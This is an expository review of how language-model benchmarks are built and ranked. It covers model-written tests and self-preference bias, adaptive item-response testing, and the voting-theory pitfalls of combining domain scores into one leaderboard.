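A model that writes a test can put its own mistakes into the answer key. Suppose it writes 100 questions, gets 20 of the answers wrong, and later makes the same mistakes when it takes the test. It scores 100%, and a model that knows every answer scores 80%.

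In *Silencer*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models write tests for one another and measured how much better each model did on its own test. They divided each model's score by the average score of all seven. This relative score was typically about 0.10 higher on a model's own mathematics test than on a human-written one, and about 0.06 higher for general knowledge. Wrong answer keys accounted for 67% of the effect in mathematics and 80% in general knowledge. The rest came from topic choice and writing style.

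Generated tests improve when several models write the questions and correct one another's answers. With these and other changes, the average correlation between generated and human-written tests rose from 0.655 to 0.833. But the models can't correct a mistake they all share.

The advantage grows when the model that writes the test also grades it. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each write texts in four less widely used languages, such as Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that had written them graded the translations. Each model ranked first on its own test. On average, a model placed itself 0.26 to 0.55 places higher than the other two placed it. When separate software did the grading, the advantage was 0.09 to 0.24 places.

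Models had an advantage on tests they generated themselves, partly because a model could translate its own repetitive writing better than its rivals could. Choosing more varied texts reduced the advantage. In a test of open-ended English prompts, Gemini and Claude had almost no advantage on their own tests, but GPT-4.1's advantage was about as large as in Bemba.

*AutoSciBench* (2026) uses Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol to build tasks for scientific agents. The same two models then compared the quality of the generated tasks with that of human-made ones, and the paper reports that the two models' assessments were consistent. Because both models also wrote tasks, this consistency can't rule out a shared preference for model-written tasks.

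A model can't reliably write an answer key for questions it can't answer itself, which is a serious limit if the test is meant for stronger models. Source documents help because they contain the answers. A model can write a question about a tax rule that wasn't in its training data if it is given the rule's text, though it may still misinterpret the rule or write an ambiguous question. Some tasks are also easier to check than to solve. For instance, a weak programmer can write a test that shows whether code sorts a list correctly, but few legal or medical questions have checks this simple.

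### Old facts and close rivals

Newly written questions prevent a model from reciting a leaked answer word for word, but they may still test familiar facts. For example, a new story about someone tripping over a tree root still tests the familiar law of negligence. Apartsin and Aperstein found that 400 generated questions shared no 13-word sequence with a sample of 491 public ones, but that sample is tiny compared with a model's training data.

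A model may have seen the handbook behind a test during training. Whether this matters depends on the purpose of the test. A clinic wants a model that knows the current guidelines, and it doesn't matter if the model learned them from that handbook. But a test of whether a model can apply an unfamiliar rule needs a rule that is newer than the model's training data or invented for the test. Lundin and colleagues suggest using revised guidelines for this purpose.

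Most of the validation also used old or small models that were far apart in ability. Sharma and colleagues' models had at most 8 billion parameters, and CoEval's four-domain contest included GPT-3.5 Turbo. Xu and colleagues found that leading models ranked much weaker ones fairly consistently but ranked one another much less reliably.

*Khmer PFGen-Bench* (2026), which tests open-ended writing in Khmer without judge models, shows that automatic scores can be less reliable when models are close in ability. A native speaker compared answers from four leading models and two small ones without knowing which model had written them. The automatic scores agreed with the speaker on 97.4% of pairs that matched a leading model with a small one, but on 59.8% of pairs of leading models, where guessing would give 50%. These results come from only one rater and 40 questions, but a buyer choosing between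 two leading models faces the harder comparison. Before relying on a generated test for that choice, the buyer could have a few experts compare the two models' answers blind and check whether they prefer the model that scored higher.

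## How does adaptive testing measure a model with fewer questions?

Running a model on thousands of questions takes time and money, and many of the answers are predictable, since a strong model will almost certainly get the easy questions right and a weak one the hard questions wrong. An adaptive test skips such questions by choosing each new question based on the model's earlier answers, as some nursing and medical licensing exams do for people. It can estimate a model's general level from a few dozen questions, but distinguishing models of similar ability or measuring several domains takes many more.

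### How much a single question reveals

Adaptive tests apply the logistic curve that Epoch AI fits to whole benchmarks to single items. In the two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

*P* = 1/(1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*))).

Here *θ* is the model's ability, *b* is the item's difficulty, and *a* is the item's discrimination, or how steeply the probability of a correct answer rises with ability. Ability is usually scaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across test-takers.

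The information in an item is *a*²*P*(1 − *P*). Information adds up over items, and the standard error of the ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total. The table shows how much information items with a discrimination of 1 give about a model of ability 1.

| Item difficulty | Chance of a correct answer | Information per item | Standard error after 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|
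| 1 | 50% | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 73% | 0.197 | 0.23 |
| −2 | 95% | 0.045 | 0.47 |

An item whose difficulty matches the model's ability provides about as much information as five and a half of the easiest items. Doubling the matched item's discrimination quadruples its information, from 0.25 to 1. But high discrimination helps only when the item's difficulty is close to the model's ability. For the same model, an item of difficulty −2 with a discrimination of 2 provides only 0.01.

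### Calibration and the testing loop

Researchers need to know each item's difficulty and discrimination before the test. They estimate both from earlier models' right and wrong answers, a step called calibration. In simulations for *Item Response Scaling Laws* (2026), accurate estimates from right and wrong answers required at least 64 test-takers, even when the items differed only in difficulty.

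A large calibration pool can contain few kinds of model. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models from a public leaderboard, but only 869 were distinct, and these covered just 50 combinations of family and size. According to the paper, this does not harm the item estimates, but it remains unclear how well those estimates fit a new kind of model.

An adaptive test runs in a loop. Suppose every item has a discrimination of 1, and the software starts with a normal distribution of abilities centered on 0.

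1. It asks an item of difficulty 0. If the answer is right, the most probable ability becomes 0.40.
2. It looks for the most informative remaining item, which now has a difficulty of about 0.40. Another right answer raises the estimate to 0.74, and a wrong one lowers it to 0.07.
3. It repeats the second step until the standard error falls below a chosen limit or the test reaches its maximum length.

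A standard error of 0.3 takes roughly 40 well-aimed items of this kind, and halving it takes about four times as many.

The share of correct answers in an adaptive test is by itself a poor measure of ability, because strong and weak models both get about half the items right when the difficulty is matched to each model. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026) points out that the chosen items are informative but not representative. To report an ordinary accuracy score, the software uses the ability estimate to predict the model's answers to all the items it didn't ask.

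### Results on language models

*Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive tests to follow models during pretraining. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested finished models with a method called ATLAS. *Leveraging Computerized Adaptive Testing for Cost-effective Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) used secret questions from a Chinese exam for medical students.

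| Study | Item bank | Calibrated on | Models tested | Items asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hofmann and colleagues | Six general benchmarks | 102 models | Six, at 61–94 stages of training each | 10–500 per benchmark |
| Li and colleagues | Five benchmarks of 627–5,600 items | 3,467–4,680 models | 386–521 per benchmark | 41–89 on average, at the strictest setting |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2,815 medical items | Over 40,000 students | 38 | 37 on average |

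Hofmann and colleagues checked how well a model's result on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests a similar ability. When they scored models by accuracy on 10 random items, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Estimating ability from random items reduced this error to 14.1, and choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three errors were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3, and accuracy on the full benchmarks also gave an error of 9.1. In longer tests, nearly all of the improvement in prediction therefore came from estimating ability instead of using accuracy. Adaptive choice still roughly halved how much scores fluctuated from one training stage to the next.

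Adaptive selection also avoided mislabelled items. In 100-item MMLU tests, it included 0.01 of them on average, compared with 0.75 for random selection. Strong models tend to fail a mislabelled item about as often as weak ones do, so the item has low discrimination and provides little information.

Li and colleagues compared their short tests with the full item banks. The errors below are in percentage points of accuracy.

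| Benchmark | Full bank | Adaptive items | Error, adaptive | Error, 100 random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 1,045 | 70 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| TruthfulQA (common falsehoods) | 627 | 48 | 2.3 | 2.1 |
| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 5,600 | 41 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 1,306 | 70 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| ARC (science) | 839 | 89 | 3.2 | 2.9 |

The adaptive tests used 89–99% fewer items than the full banks, but 100 random items estimated accuracy better on three of the five benchmarks. Someone who wants to know what share of questions a model will get right may therefore gain little from adaptive testing. The adaptive tests estimated ability better than random items on four benchmarks and tied on GSM8K.

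The medical study reports a correlation of 0.988 between ability estimates from the adaptive test and from the full question bank. Average testing time fell from almost seven hours to about eight minutes. The study also reports that both tests ranked all 38 models in exactly the same order. This is hard to believe because the adaptive test stopped at a standard error of about 0.3, while 14 of the 37 neighbouring pairs of models differed by 0.02 or less on the full bank. A test with that much error would put some of those pairs in the wrong order.

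The published results also give Qwen2.5-3B a lower ability estimate than Qwen2.5-7B, although it answered 62.5% of its adaptive questions correctly and the larger model answered 43.5%. The smaller model would have needed much easier questions, but most items in the bank have nearly the same difficulty. Some estimates may have been listed beside the wrong models. If so, the 0.988 would also be too high, so it needs checking against the raw data.

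### When random questions do almost as well

Adaptive selection gains less over random selection when all items discriminate about equally, as they do in the medical bank, where discrimination averages 1.01 with a standard deviation of only 0.08. In Zheng and colleagues' simulations, the adaptive test needed an average of 58 of the bank's 2,815 items to reach the chosen precision, and random selection needed 89. Most of the reduction therefore comes from accepting a less precise result than the full bank gives, which lets even random selection skip 97% of the items. Adaptive selection then cuts the remaining items by about a third.

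Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, suggest the spread of the items' discrimination, divided by its average, as a rule of thumb for when adaptive testing will help. On AIR-Bench 2024, a safety test where this ratio is high (0.92), six adaptively chosen items gave a rank correlation of 0.91 with the full 5,694-item test, compared with 0.73 for six random items. With about 50 items, random selection did as well as adaptive selection.

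The rule has exceptions. SafetyBench has an equally high spread (0.93), but random selection reached a correlation of 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection hadn't reached it with 3,000. SimpleSafety has the lowest spread of the six benchmarks (0.46), yet with 20 items adaptive selection reached a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.75 for random selection. An evaluator who has complete results for some earlier models can use them to check whether adaptive selection beats random selection.

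Adaptive testing saves far fewer questions when the models being compared have similar ability. Each model has to answer about 128 items matched to its ability, with a discrimination of 1, for a gap of 0.5 in ability to be twice its standard error. For a gap of 0.1, each needs about 3,200, which is more than the whole medical bank contains.

### Covering several domains

In a test that spans several domains, the most informative items may come mostly from one domain. Suppose a bank contains law items with a discrimination of 1 and coding items with a discrimination of 2, all of suitable difficulty. Each coding item provides four times as much information as a law item, so the software will keep selecting coding items and then report the result as general ability.

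Hofmann and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they fitted a single ability to all six of their benchmarks. Amber-6.7B became less truthful during training, and its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell. But its estimated ability rose, because the calibration had given most weight to the TruthfulQA items that followed the general trend. The researchers went back to estimating a separate ability for each benchmark.

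The simplest remedy is a quota. It could require the software to use 20 law items and 20 coding items, choosing the most informative ones within each domain. In the example above, this raises the standard error only from 0.16, for 40 coding items, to 0.20. However, the coding items still supply 80% of the information, so the single ability estimate mostly reflects coding even though half the items are about law.

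Ranking models by domain requires a separate ability estimate for each domain. With 20 items per domain, the standard error would be about 0.22 in coding and 0.45 in law, so law would need 80 items to match coding.

Software can avoid asking some of these questions by estimating the abilities jointly, so that a good coding result also raises the law estimate. If the two abilities have a correlation of 0.9 across models, knowing a model's coding ability exactly gives about as much information about its law ability as 20 law questions. At a correlation of 0.5, which is more realistic for models of similar strength, it gives little more information than one law question. Joint estimation also moves every model's estimates towards the typical pattern, which can hide the unusual strengths that a domain test is meant to find.

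Researchers have tested adaptive selection that estimates several abilities on language models, but not to rank the models by profession. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. Their method used a new model's answers to adaptively chosen items to predict its accuracy on 112 other tasks. The average error was just under 7 percentage points after 16 items and still just under 6 after 128. A few questions are thus enough to establish a model's general level, but its results on particular tasks remain hard to predict. The method favours items that help predict results across many tasks and has no quotas for domains.

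Krumdick and colleagues also accounted for differences in what items cost to run. An item from one task about faulty tables cost 60 times as much as an MMLU question about world religions. Favouring cheaper items reduced the text needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 tokens to 22,000. In a professional test, the same rule could favour short factual questions over long contracts and case files.

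Other work comes close to a domain test. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* tried a version that estimates several abilities on a company's AI agent. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* estimates a separate ability for each MMLU subject, but it uses complete sets of answers. Li and colleagues recommend limits on content so that short tests don't overemphasise narrow skills, but their selection procedure doesn't include them. *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) lists adaptive testing of many separate skills as future work.

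*Are We Testing Too Much?* (Ling, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 119 papers, describes adaptive methods that use more questions in groups where the results are uncertain and then correct for the uneven selection. No one seems to have compared domain rankings with and without quotas yet, checking both against full tests in every domain.

### DepthCharge and follow-up questions

*DepthCharge* (Sheppert, 2026) adapts to a model's answers without a calibrated item bank. It starts with broad questions about a subject and then asks about concepts the model mentioned in its correct answers. If a model correctly explains a flu treatment and mentions neuraminidase inhibitors, the next question may be about those drugs. Software looks up a fact before writing each question, and an LLM judge checks whether the answer contains that fact. The facts come from Wikipedia summaries at depths 1–3,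 full Wikipedia articles at depths 4–6 and professional sources at depths 7–9.

The system asks 30 questions at each depth and multiplies the accuracies so far to get a survival rate. If a model gets 80% right at the first depth and 50% at each of the next two, its survival rate falls from 80% to 40% and then 20%. The final score is the sum of these rates, here 0.8 + 0.4 + 0.2 = 1.4, and testing stops when the survival rate drops below 20%. Sheppert tested five leading models in four subjects but did not name the models.

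| Model | Medicine | Constitutional law | Ancient Rome | Quantum computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.55 | 6.49 | 4.96 | 5.33 |
| B | 5.41 | 4.16 | 5.36 | 5.06 |
| C | 5.17 | 5.22 | 4.79 | 6.06 |
| D | 4.85 | 6.94 | 5.24 | 6.21 |
| E | 3.52 | 3.62 | 4.07 | 3.45 |

No model led in all four subjects. Sheppert estimates a standard error of 0.3 for Model A's score in medicine. If the other scores are equally uncertain, a gap must be at least about 0.8 to be statistically significant. Only Model A's lead in medicine is that large, and the lead in Ancient Rome is just 0.12. There is stronger evidence that Models A and D have different strengths, since A scores 2.70 higher than D in medicine and 0.88 lower in quantum computing.

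The scores vary more than accuracy does, partly because multiplication magnifies small differences. A model with a steady accuracy of 85% would score about 4.4, and one with 90% would score about 7.1. Multiplication also magnifies the margins of error.

The choice of follow-up questions is a bigger problem for rankings. A model that volunteers obscure details may get harder questions than one that gives short, safe answers. The type of source limits this effect, but nobody has measured the difficulty of individual questions. A wrong answer also ends a line of questioning, so later questions cover only topics the model has already done well on. DepthCharge therefore measures how far a model can follow up on its own correct answers, and a model could score well while knowing little about large parts of the subject.

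### Different tests, old calibrations and unusual failures

In any adaptive test, two models may answer different questions, so an error in a question's estimated difficulty can favour one of them instead of affecting both. Ling and colleagues add that adaptive tests are slower than their length suggests, because the software has to receive each answer before it can choose the next question.

A short fixed test avoids both problems. Spagliardi and colleagues used the calibration to pick one informative set of items for all models. On AIR-Bench 2024, the rank correlation with the full test was 0.95 for 38 fixed items and 0.94 for 38 adaptive ones. The fixed set may be the better choice for a public leaderboard, although developers can train on it more easily.

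Calibration also goes out of date. When Li and colleagues calibrated the ARC items on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error in estimated ability was 0.126, compared with 0.084 when they divided the models at random. If newer models have trained on an item, its old difficulty estimate is too high for them, and each correct answer raises their estimated ability too much.

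Adaptive testing also works less well for the strongest models. Items that no calibration model solved all look equally hard, so they can't be used to measure how far a new model surpasses the old ones. In the medical study, the hardest item had a difficulty of 1.44, while OpenAI's o1 had an ability of 2.25 on the full bank. Because no item was hard enough to match its ability, o1 needed 73 questions, compared with 23 for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Today's leading models would probably need even more.

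A new model may also fail in a pattern that the calibration models didn't show. Zheng and colleagues warn that a language model can solve complex medical problems and still lack basic knowledge that matters for safety. An adaptive test is not good at finding such gaps, because it no longer gives easy questions after a few correct answers.

Evaluators can look for these gaps by adding some random questions from each domain and comparing the results with the predictions from the ability estimate. A model expected to get 95% of easy law questions right would miss six or more out of 20 by chance less than once in a thousand tests, so that result would justify running the full law test.

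## How are domain scores combined into one ranking, and what can go wrong?

Combining domain scores into one ranking requires a rule, and different rules can put different models first on the same scores. Under some rules, adding a third model can reverse the order of the first two.

### Four rules

The most common rule is to average the scores. This treats a point in law as equal to a point in coding, so domains where scores vary more have more influence on the ranking. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) also question whether a high score on one task should make up for a low score on another. For example, a hospital wouldn't accept a model that gives dangerous medical advice just because it writes excellent code.

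Averaging ranks avoids the scale problem, because a one-place lead counts the same whether the gap is 1 point or 20. HELM used a version of this called the mean win rate, which is the share of comparisons with other models that a model wins. With *m* models and no ties, the win rate is (*m* − average rank)/(*m* − 1), so both measures give the same order.

Pairwise majority compares two models at a time and puts the one that does better in more domains higher.

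In the Elo system, which comes from chess, the winner of each comparison takes points from the loser, and takes more if it had the lower rating. The Bradley-Terry model also produces ratings, but from all the comparisons at once. As *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) explains, Bradley-Terry gives each model a strength *β* and assumes that model *i* beats model *j* with probability 1/(1 + exp(*β*ⱼ − *β*ᵢ)). Software finds the strengths that best fit the results and rescales them to look like Elo ratings.

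| Rule | Assumption about scales | Effect of missing results |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | A point is worth the same in every domain | Skipping a hard test raises the average |
| Average rank | A place is worth the same in every domain | Ranks among different sets of models aren't comparable |
| Pairwise majority | Only the order within each domain matters | Different pairs may share different domains |
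| Elo or Bradley-Terry | Only the order matters, and one strength per model explains it | A skipped test leaves the rating unchanged |

Suppose Model A takes only an easy test and scores 90, while Model B scores 92 on the same test and 60 on a hard one. B's average is 76, so it ranks below A even though it scored higher on the only test they share. Elo ratings would put B ahead because they compare models only on shared tests. But Elo works well only if scores are missing for reasons unrelated to how the models would have done. Developers choose which results to publish, so they can protect a model's rating by leaving out tests it would lose.

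### A third model that changes the winner

When domain results are combined by averaging ranks, adding a third model can reverse the order of the first two. If Model A beats Model B in three of five domains, A's average rank is 1.4 and B's is 1.6, so A leads. If Model C is then added and the order is A, B, C in those three domains and B, C, A in the other two, A's average rank becomes 1.8 while B's stays at 1.6, so B leads.

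| Model | Average rank before C | Rank in three domains | Rank in two domains | Average rank with C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.4 | 1 | 3 | 1.8 |
| B | 1.6 | 2 | 1 | 1.6 |
| C | – | 3 | 2 | 2.6 |

B now leads, though no result for A or B has changed. In the two domains where B beats A, C now ranks between them, so A finishes two places behind B instead of one. C scores below B in every domain, so it could be a smaller version of B from the same developer. A company could therefore move its main model into first place by releasing a second, weaker one.

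The Bradley-Terry model also puts B first. When every pair is compared equally often, it ranks models by their number of wins, and B wins 7 of its 10 comparisons while A wins 6. Pairwise majority keeps A in first place, because A beats each of the others in three of the five domains. The average scores of A and B don't change either, because they don't depend on C's scores.

The switch to B is partly justified. C's position suggests that A loses its two weak domains by a wide margin, which the ranks of A and B alone can't show. But an evaluator who has the scores can measure those margins directly.

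### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that problems of this kind affect every voting system that ranks three or more candidates. Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, apply his theorem to benchmarks by treating models as candidates and tasks as voters. If a rule uses only the ranking in each domain, it can't meet all four of these conditions:

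- It gives a consistent overall ranking for every possible combination of domain rankings.
- A model that beats another in every domain also ranks above it overall.
- No single domain decides the overall order by itself.
- The overall order of two models depends only on how those two compare in each domain.

The example with C violates the last condition, known as the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Pairwise majority meets that condition but can violate the first. If the rankings in three domains are A > B > C, B > C > A and C > A > B, then A beats B in two of the three domains, B beats C in two, and C beats A in two, so no model comes first.

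The theorem doesn't apply to average scores, because averaging uses the size of the gaps between models as well as their order. But averaging assumes that a point in one domain is worth the same as a point in any other.

The theorem shows that every rank-based rule must fail on some combination of rankings, but not how often. Rofin and colleagues measured this by starting with two random systems from the GLUE leaderboard, adding the other 28 one at a time, and counting how often a new system changed the order of those already ranked. The order never changed when systems were ranked by average score. On average, it changed 8.0 times under the average-rank rule and 2.8 times under Copeland's rule, which ranks each system by its majority wins minus its majority losses. However, Copeland's rule left several systems tied.

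### Diverse tests and unstable rankings

Zhang and Hardt argue that a benchmark can't have both very different tasks and a very stable ranking. They score task diversity from 0, where every task ranks the models identically, to 1, where the rankings have nothing in common.

One way to test the stability of average scores is to calculate what would happen if some of a task's correct answers were replaced at random. If half of a coding test had random answers, every expected gap between models on that test would shrink by half, but their expected order would stay the same. In the overall average, this has the same effect as halving the weight of coding. The method therefore measures how far a change in weights can move the ranking, as in the earlier two-model example, where the share of law decided the winner.

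Diversity and this kind of instability had a correlation of 0.96 across the benchmarks examined. The most diverse real benchmark was the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models, with a diversity of 0.82. Even when every task on that leaderboard kept at least half of its original answers, one of the 100 models could move by 45% of the possible distance, or about 45 places. SuperGLUE, with a diversity of 0.13, was much more stable.

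Both ends of this relationship follow from arithmetic. For example, if every task ranks the models identically, no set of positive weights can change the order. In the experiment, real benchmarks fell roughly on a line between that extreme and random rankings. The figures describe the worst changes that a computer search could find, so ordinary changes in weights would usually move models much less. The results also depend on which models are compared. Zhang and Hardt used only the top 100 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard, and models of similar ability swap places more easily.

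For rankings based on win rates, the researchers took the top fifth of the models and searched for weaker models whose addition would disturb the order most. The correlation between diversity and instability was lower, at 0.61. In more than half of the 11 rankings, at least one model moved half the possible distance or more. These rankings are weaker evidence than they may appear, because they come from only three projects and seven are about image generation.

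A benchmark that covers law, medicine and coding is useful because models can rank differently in each domain, but these differences also make the overall ranking sensitive to how the domains are weighted. An evaluator who picks only domains where models rank similarly would get a stable ranking that gives little information about any one field.

### When majority voting works

Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked for real cases where majority voting goes wrong. They used HELM's results for 57 MMLU subjects, but their voters are metrics, such as accuracy, speed and length of output, and not domains. In formal logic, they found this cycle:

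| Model | Accuracy | Time (seconds) | Output length (bytes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 1.17 |
| Qwen1.5 | 0.49 | 0.32 | 2.00 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 1.00 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

A search of every trio of metrics and models, up to about 30,000 combinations per subject, found at least one cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects. This result sounds worse than it is, because a single cycle was enough for a subject to be counted.

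When models are ordered by average rank, adding one model can reverse the order of others. Gordienko and colleagues took the 15 most accurate models in each subject, ranked them by their average rank on accuracy, time and length, then added one more model. In 44 subjects, they found an addition that reversed the order of at least two of the original models. In world history, adding Llama 2, which was less accurate than all 15, dropped Claude 3 Opus from third place to fifth.

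In tests on many small sets of models and metrics, majority voting gave a consistent ranking in 93.65% of cases, compared with 66.64% for random rankings. The share was lower for larger sets. With three metrics, it fell from 98.3% for three models to 80.0% for nine.

The paper gives three conditions, any one of which guarantees a consistent majority ranking. The first two also require an odd number of voters.

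- **Single-peaked rankings.** The models can be arranged on one line so that each voter has a favourite point and ranks models lower the further they are from it in either direction. The line might run from the best coder to the best writer, with coding tests favouring one end and marketing tests the other.
- **Group-separable rankings.** Any set of three or more models can be split into two groups so that each voter ranks one whole group above the other. The example with A, B and C qualifies, because A is either above both of the others or below both in every domain.
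- **Nearly identical rankings.** Any two voters disagree about the order of at most one pair of models.

These proofs also hold when the voters are domains. The frequencies don't carry over, because accuracy often conflicts with speed, whereas a model that is good in one domain tends to be good in others. Cycles should therefore be rarer with domains as voters than with accuracy and speed, though they may become more common among leading models of similar ability. Among the five BenchHub models whose ranks in six subject groups appear earlier, majority voting produces no cycle, but Mistral-Small-3.2 and Qwen3-14B tie, each ranking higher in three groups.

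If there is a cycle, Gordienko and colleagues recommend checking whether one model still beats all the others. If none does, the evaluator can report a shortlist, the smallest group whose members each beat every model outside the group. Someone who only needs to choose a model may not need a complete ranking.

### A ranking built for banks

*Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (Hudson, 2026) describes a ranking developed at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. It uses published results for 288 models and works in four steps.

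1. It assigns 452 benchmarks to 41 work activities from O\*NET, such as "Getting Information". One benchmark can count towards several activities.
2. It gives each benchmark a weight.
3. It runs an Elo tournament within each activity. For every pair of models with a score on the same benchmark, the higher score wins, and the benchmark's weight determines how many points change hands. It then rescales the ratings to a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10.
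4. It averages the activity ratings into scores for 38 areas of banking, such as payments and customer management, from an industry standard called BIAN.

The weight is the product of three factors, each between 0 and 1:

weight = discrimination × coverage × recency.

Discrimination measures how far apart the ten best recent models score on the benchmark. Coverage is based on the share of recent models that have a score on it, and recency on how new those models are. A saturated benchmark loses its weight automatically because its discrimination falls towards zero.

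Suppose a new compliance test separates the best models very well (0.9), but few models have taken it (0.2) and most of those are fairly old (0.3). Its weight is 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.054. A general test that separates them half as well (0.45) but scores 0.9 on the other two factors has a weight of 0.36, almost seven times as high. None of the three factors measures how relevant the test is to banking.

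Low coverage reduces a test's influence a second time because each model has fewer opponents on that test in the tournament. Suppose 100 models have taken a general test and 20 of them have taken the compliance test. Each of the 20 gets 99 comparisons from the general test and 19 from the compliance test, and the coverage factor makes each compliance comparison count a fifth as much. If the other factors are equal, the compliance test has about 4% of the general test's influence on a model's rating.

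Hudson treats coverage as a measure of confidence and acknowledges that this is a problem for specialist tests. A bank could instead give a compliance test a fixed weight and publish a wide margin of error with the result.

#### What separates the banking areas

Hudson reports that rankings vary substantially between areas of banking, and that open-weight models compete with or beat closed ones in several of them. The paper compares models' overall ranks with their ranks in IT management, customer management, compliance and market operations, and the differences are larger in some of these areas than in others.

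Some of the differences may have little to do with banking. A quarter of the compliance score comes from the activity "Identifying Objects, Actions, and Events". Most of its 137 benchmarks test models on images, video and screen use, and one covers describing music. A model could therefore drop in the compliance ranking because it is bad at reading images. By contrast, the trade banking and wholesale trading scores both depend entirely on "Analyzing Data or Information", so their rankings are always identical.

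Seventeen of the 41 activities, including negotiation and staff management, have no public benchmarks. Hudson keeps them in the framework to make the gaps visible and recommends using the scores only to choose which models to test further.

The formula has a modest effect on the broad order. Hudson compared it with three simpler versions, including one that weights every benchmark equally, and all the rank correlations were above 0.90. But those correlations are across models of widely different ability. Within the top ten for IT management, using discrimination alone moved one model by four places.

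### Rankings for a chosen set of questions

*ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) lets the user define the domain. A biochemist can type "immunology", and the software finds test items with a similar meaning in a pool drawn from several benchmarks. It then ranks the language models on each item and combines those rankings with the Plackett-Luce model, which extends Bradley-Terry to comparisons of more than two language models at a time.

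To check whether topics change the ranking, the study compared rankings on 40 topics and on random items with the ranking on the whole pool. The table shows the average Kendall correlations with the whole-pool ranking.

| Items | Random | Chosen by topic |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| 1,000 | 0.93 | 0.83 |
| 10,000 | 0.98 | 0.91 |

The random sets provide a chance baseline, which many domain comparisons lack. With 1,000 items, about 8.5% of model pairs change order in a topic ranking, compared with 3.5% in a random one. Topic therefore affects rankings beyond chance, but with 100 items most of the reordering would also occur in a random set. Part of the topic effect may come from format, since the items on one topic can come mainly from one or two benchmarks.

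Similar wording doesn't guarantee that an item tests the topic. A search for "perfume" returned a school arithmetic problem about a perfume company.

ONEBench can combine results from models that took different tests. Its rankings stayed close to those based on average scores even after the researchers removed 95% of the results. They removed results at random, though, so the experiment doesn't show that the method works when developers publish only their best scores.

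Ghosh and colleagues also describe their method as independent of irrelevant alternatives. The method assumes that the odds between A and B don't depend on which other models are present, but its estimates of those odds can. In the five-domain example, the estimated strengths are 0.60 for A and 0.40 for B before C is added, and 0.32 for A, 0.53 for B and 0.15 for C afterwards, so the order of A and B still reverses.

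#### A leaderboard for every prompt

Chatbot Arena has too few votes to rank models separately in narrow fields. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (Frick, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 0.6% of the site's prompts are about SQL, a database language, and that a stable SQL ranking needs 3,000 to 5,000 votes. At that rate, the site would have to collect at least 500,000 votes in total.

One solution is to train a language model to predict the ranking from the prompt, using up to 1.5 million votes on 130 models. The trained model reads a prompt and gives each of the 130 models a Bradley-Terry strength for that prompt, without seeing any answers. To rank models for a company, the software predicts the win rates on each of the company's prompts and then finds the single set of strengths that best fits those rates.

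For mathematics and Chinese, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to produce a ranking close to the one from actual votes. Both categories are large and were well represented in the training votes, so a narrow legal specialty might need more data.

Frick and colleagues also built a router, which sends each prompt to the model with the highest predicted strength. In January 2025 it scored 1,389 on Chatbot Arena, 25 points above the best single model available to it. That lead means winning about 54% of comparisons, so choosing a model for each prompt helped only a little on average. When each system was scored on its own weakest category, the router led by 51 points, equivalent to winning about 57%, which suggests that the main benefit was avoiding the top model's weak areas.

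The predictions have the same limits as the votes. A person who asks a legal question may prefer a fluent answer with a wrong citation, and the trained model would learn that preference.

### Letting users set the weights

A simpler alternative is to publish the domain scores and let users weight them. Rofin and colleagues' software lets users enter their own priorities. It can also give each group of tests equal weight, so a domain with ten tests doesn't count ten times as much as a domain with one. In majority voting, an evaluator can give an important domain more weight by counting its ranking two or three times.

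The same reasoning applies to differences between people. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Garbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) argues that averaging everyone's preferences hides those of individual users, and calls for rankings that reflect them. As a compromise, *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) proposes replacing the single global ranking with a small portfolio of rankings.

Most users don't know exactly how much each domain should count, so a leaderboard should also show how far the weights can change before a different model ranks first. If a model stays first whenever law makes up between 20% and 70% of the total, a law firm doesn't need an exact figure. But weights alone can't prevent a good average from hiding a serious weakness. Hudson recommends setting minimum scores for activities where failure would be dangerous.

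### The case for a single score

A single score lets researchers follow progress over time. Using its Capabilities Index, Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months. With separate domain rankings, the leading model and the length of its lead could differ by domain.

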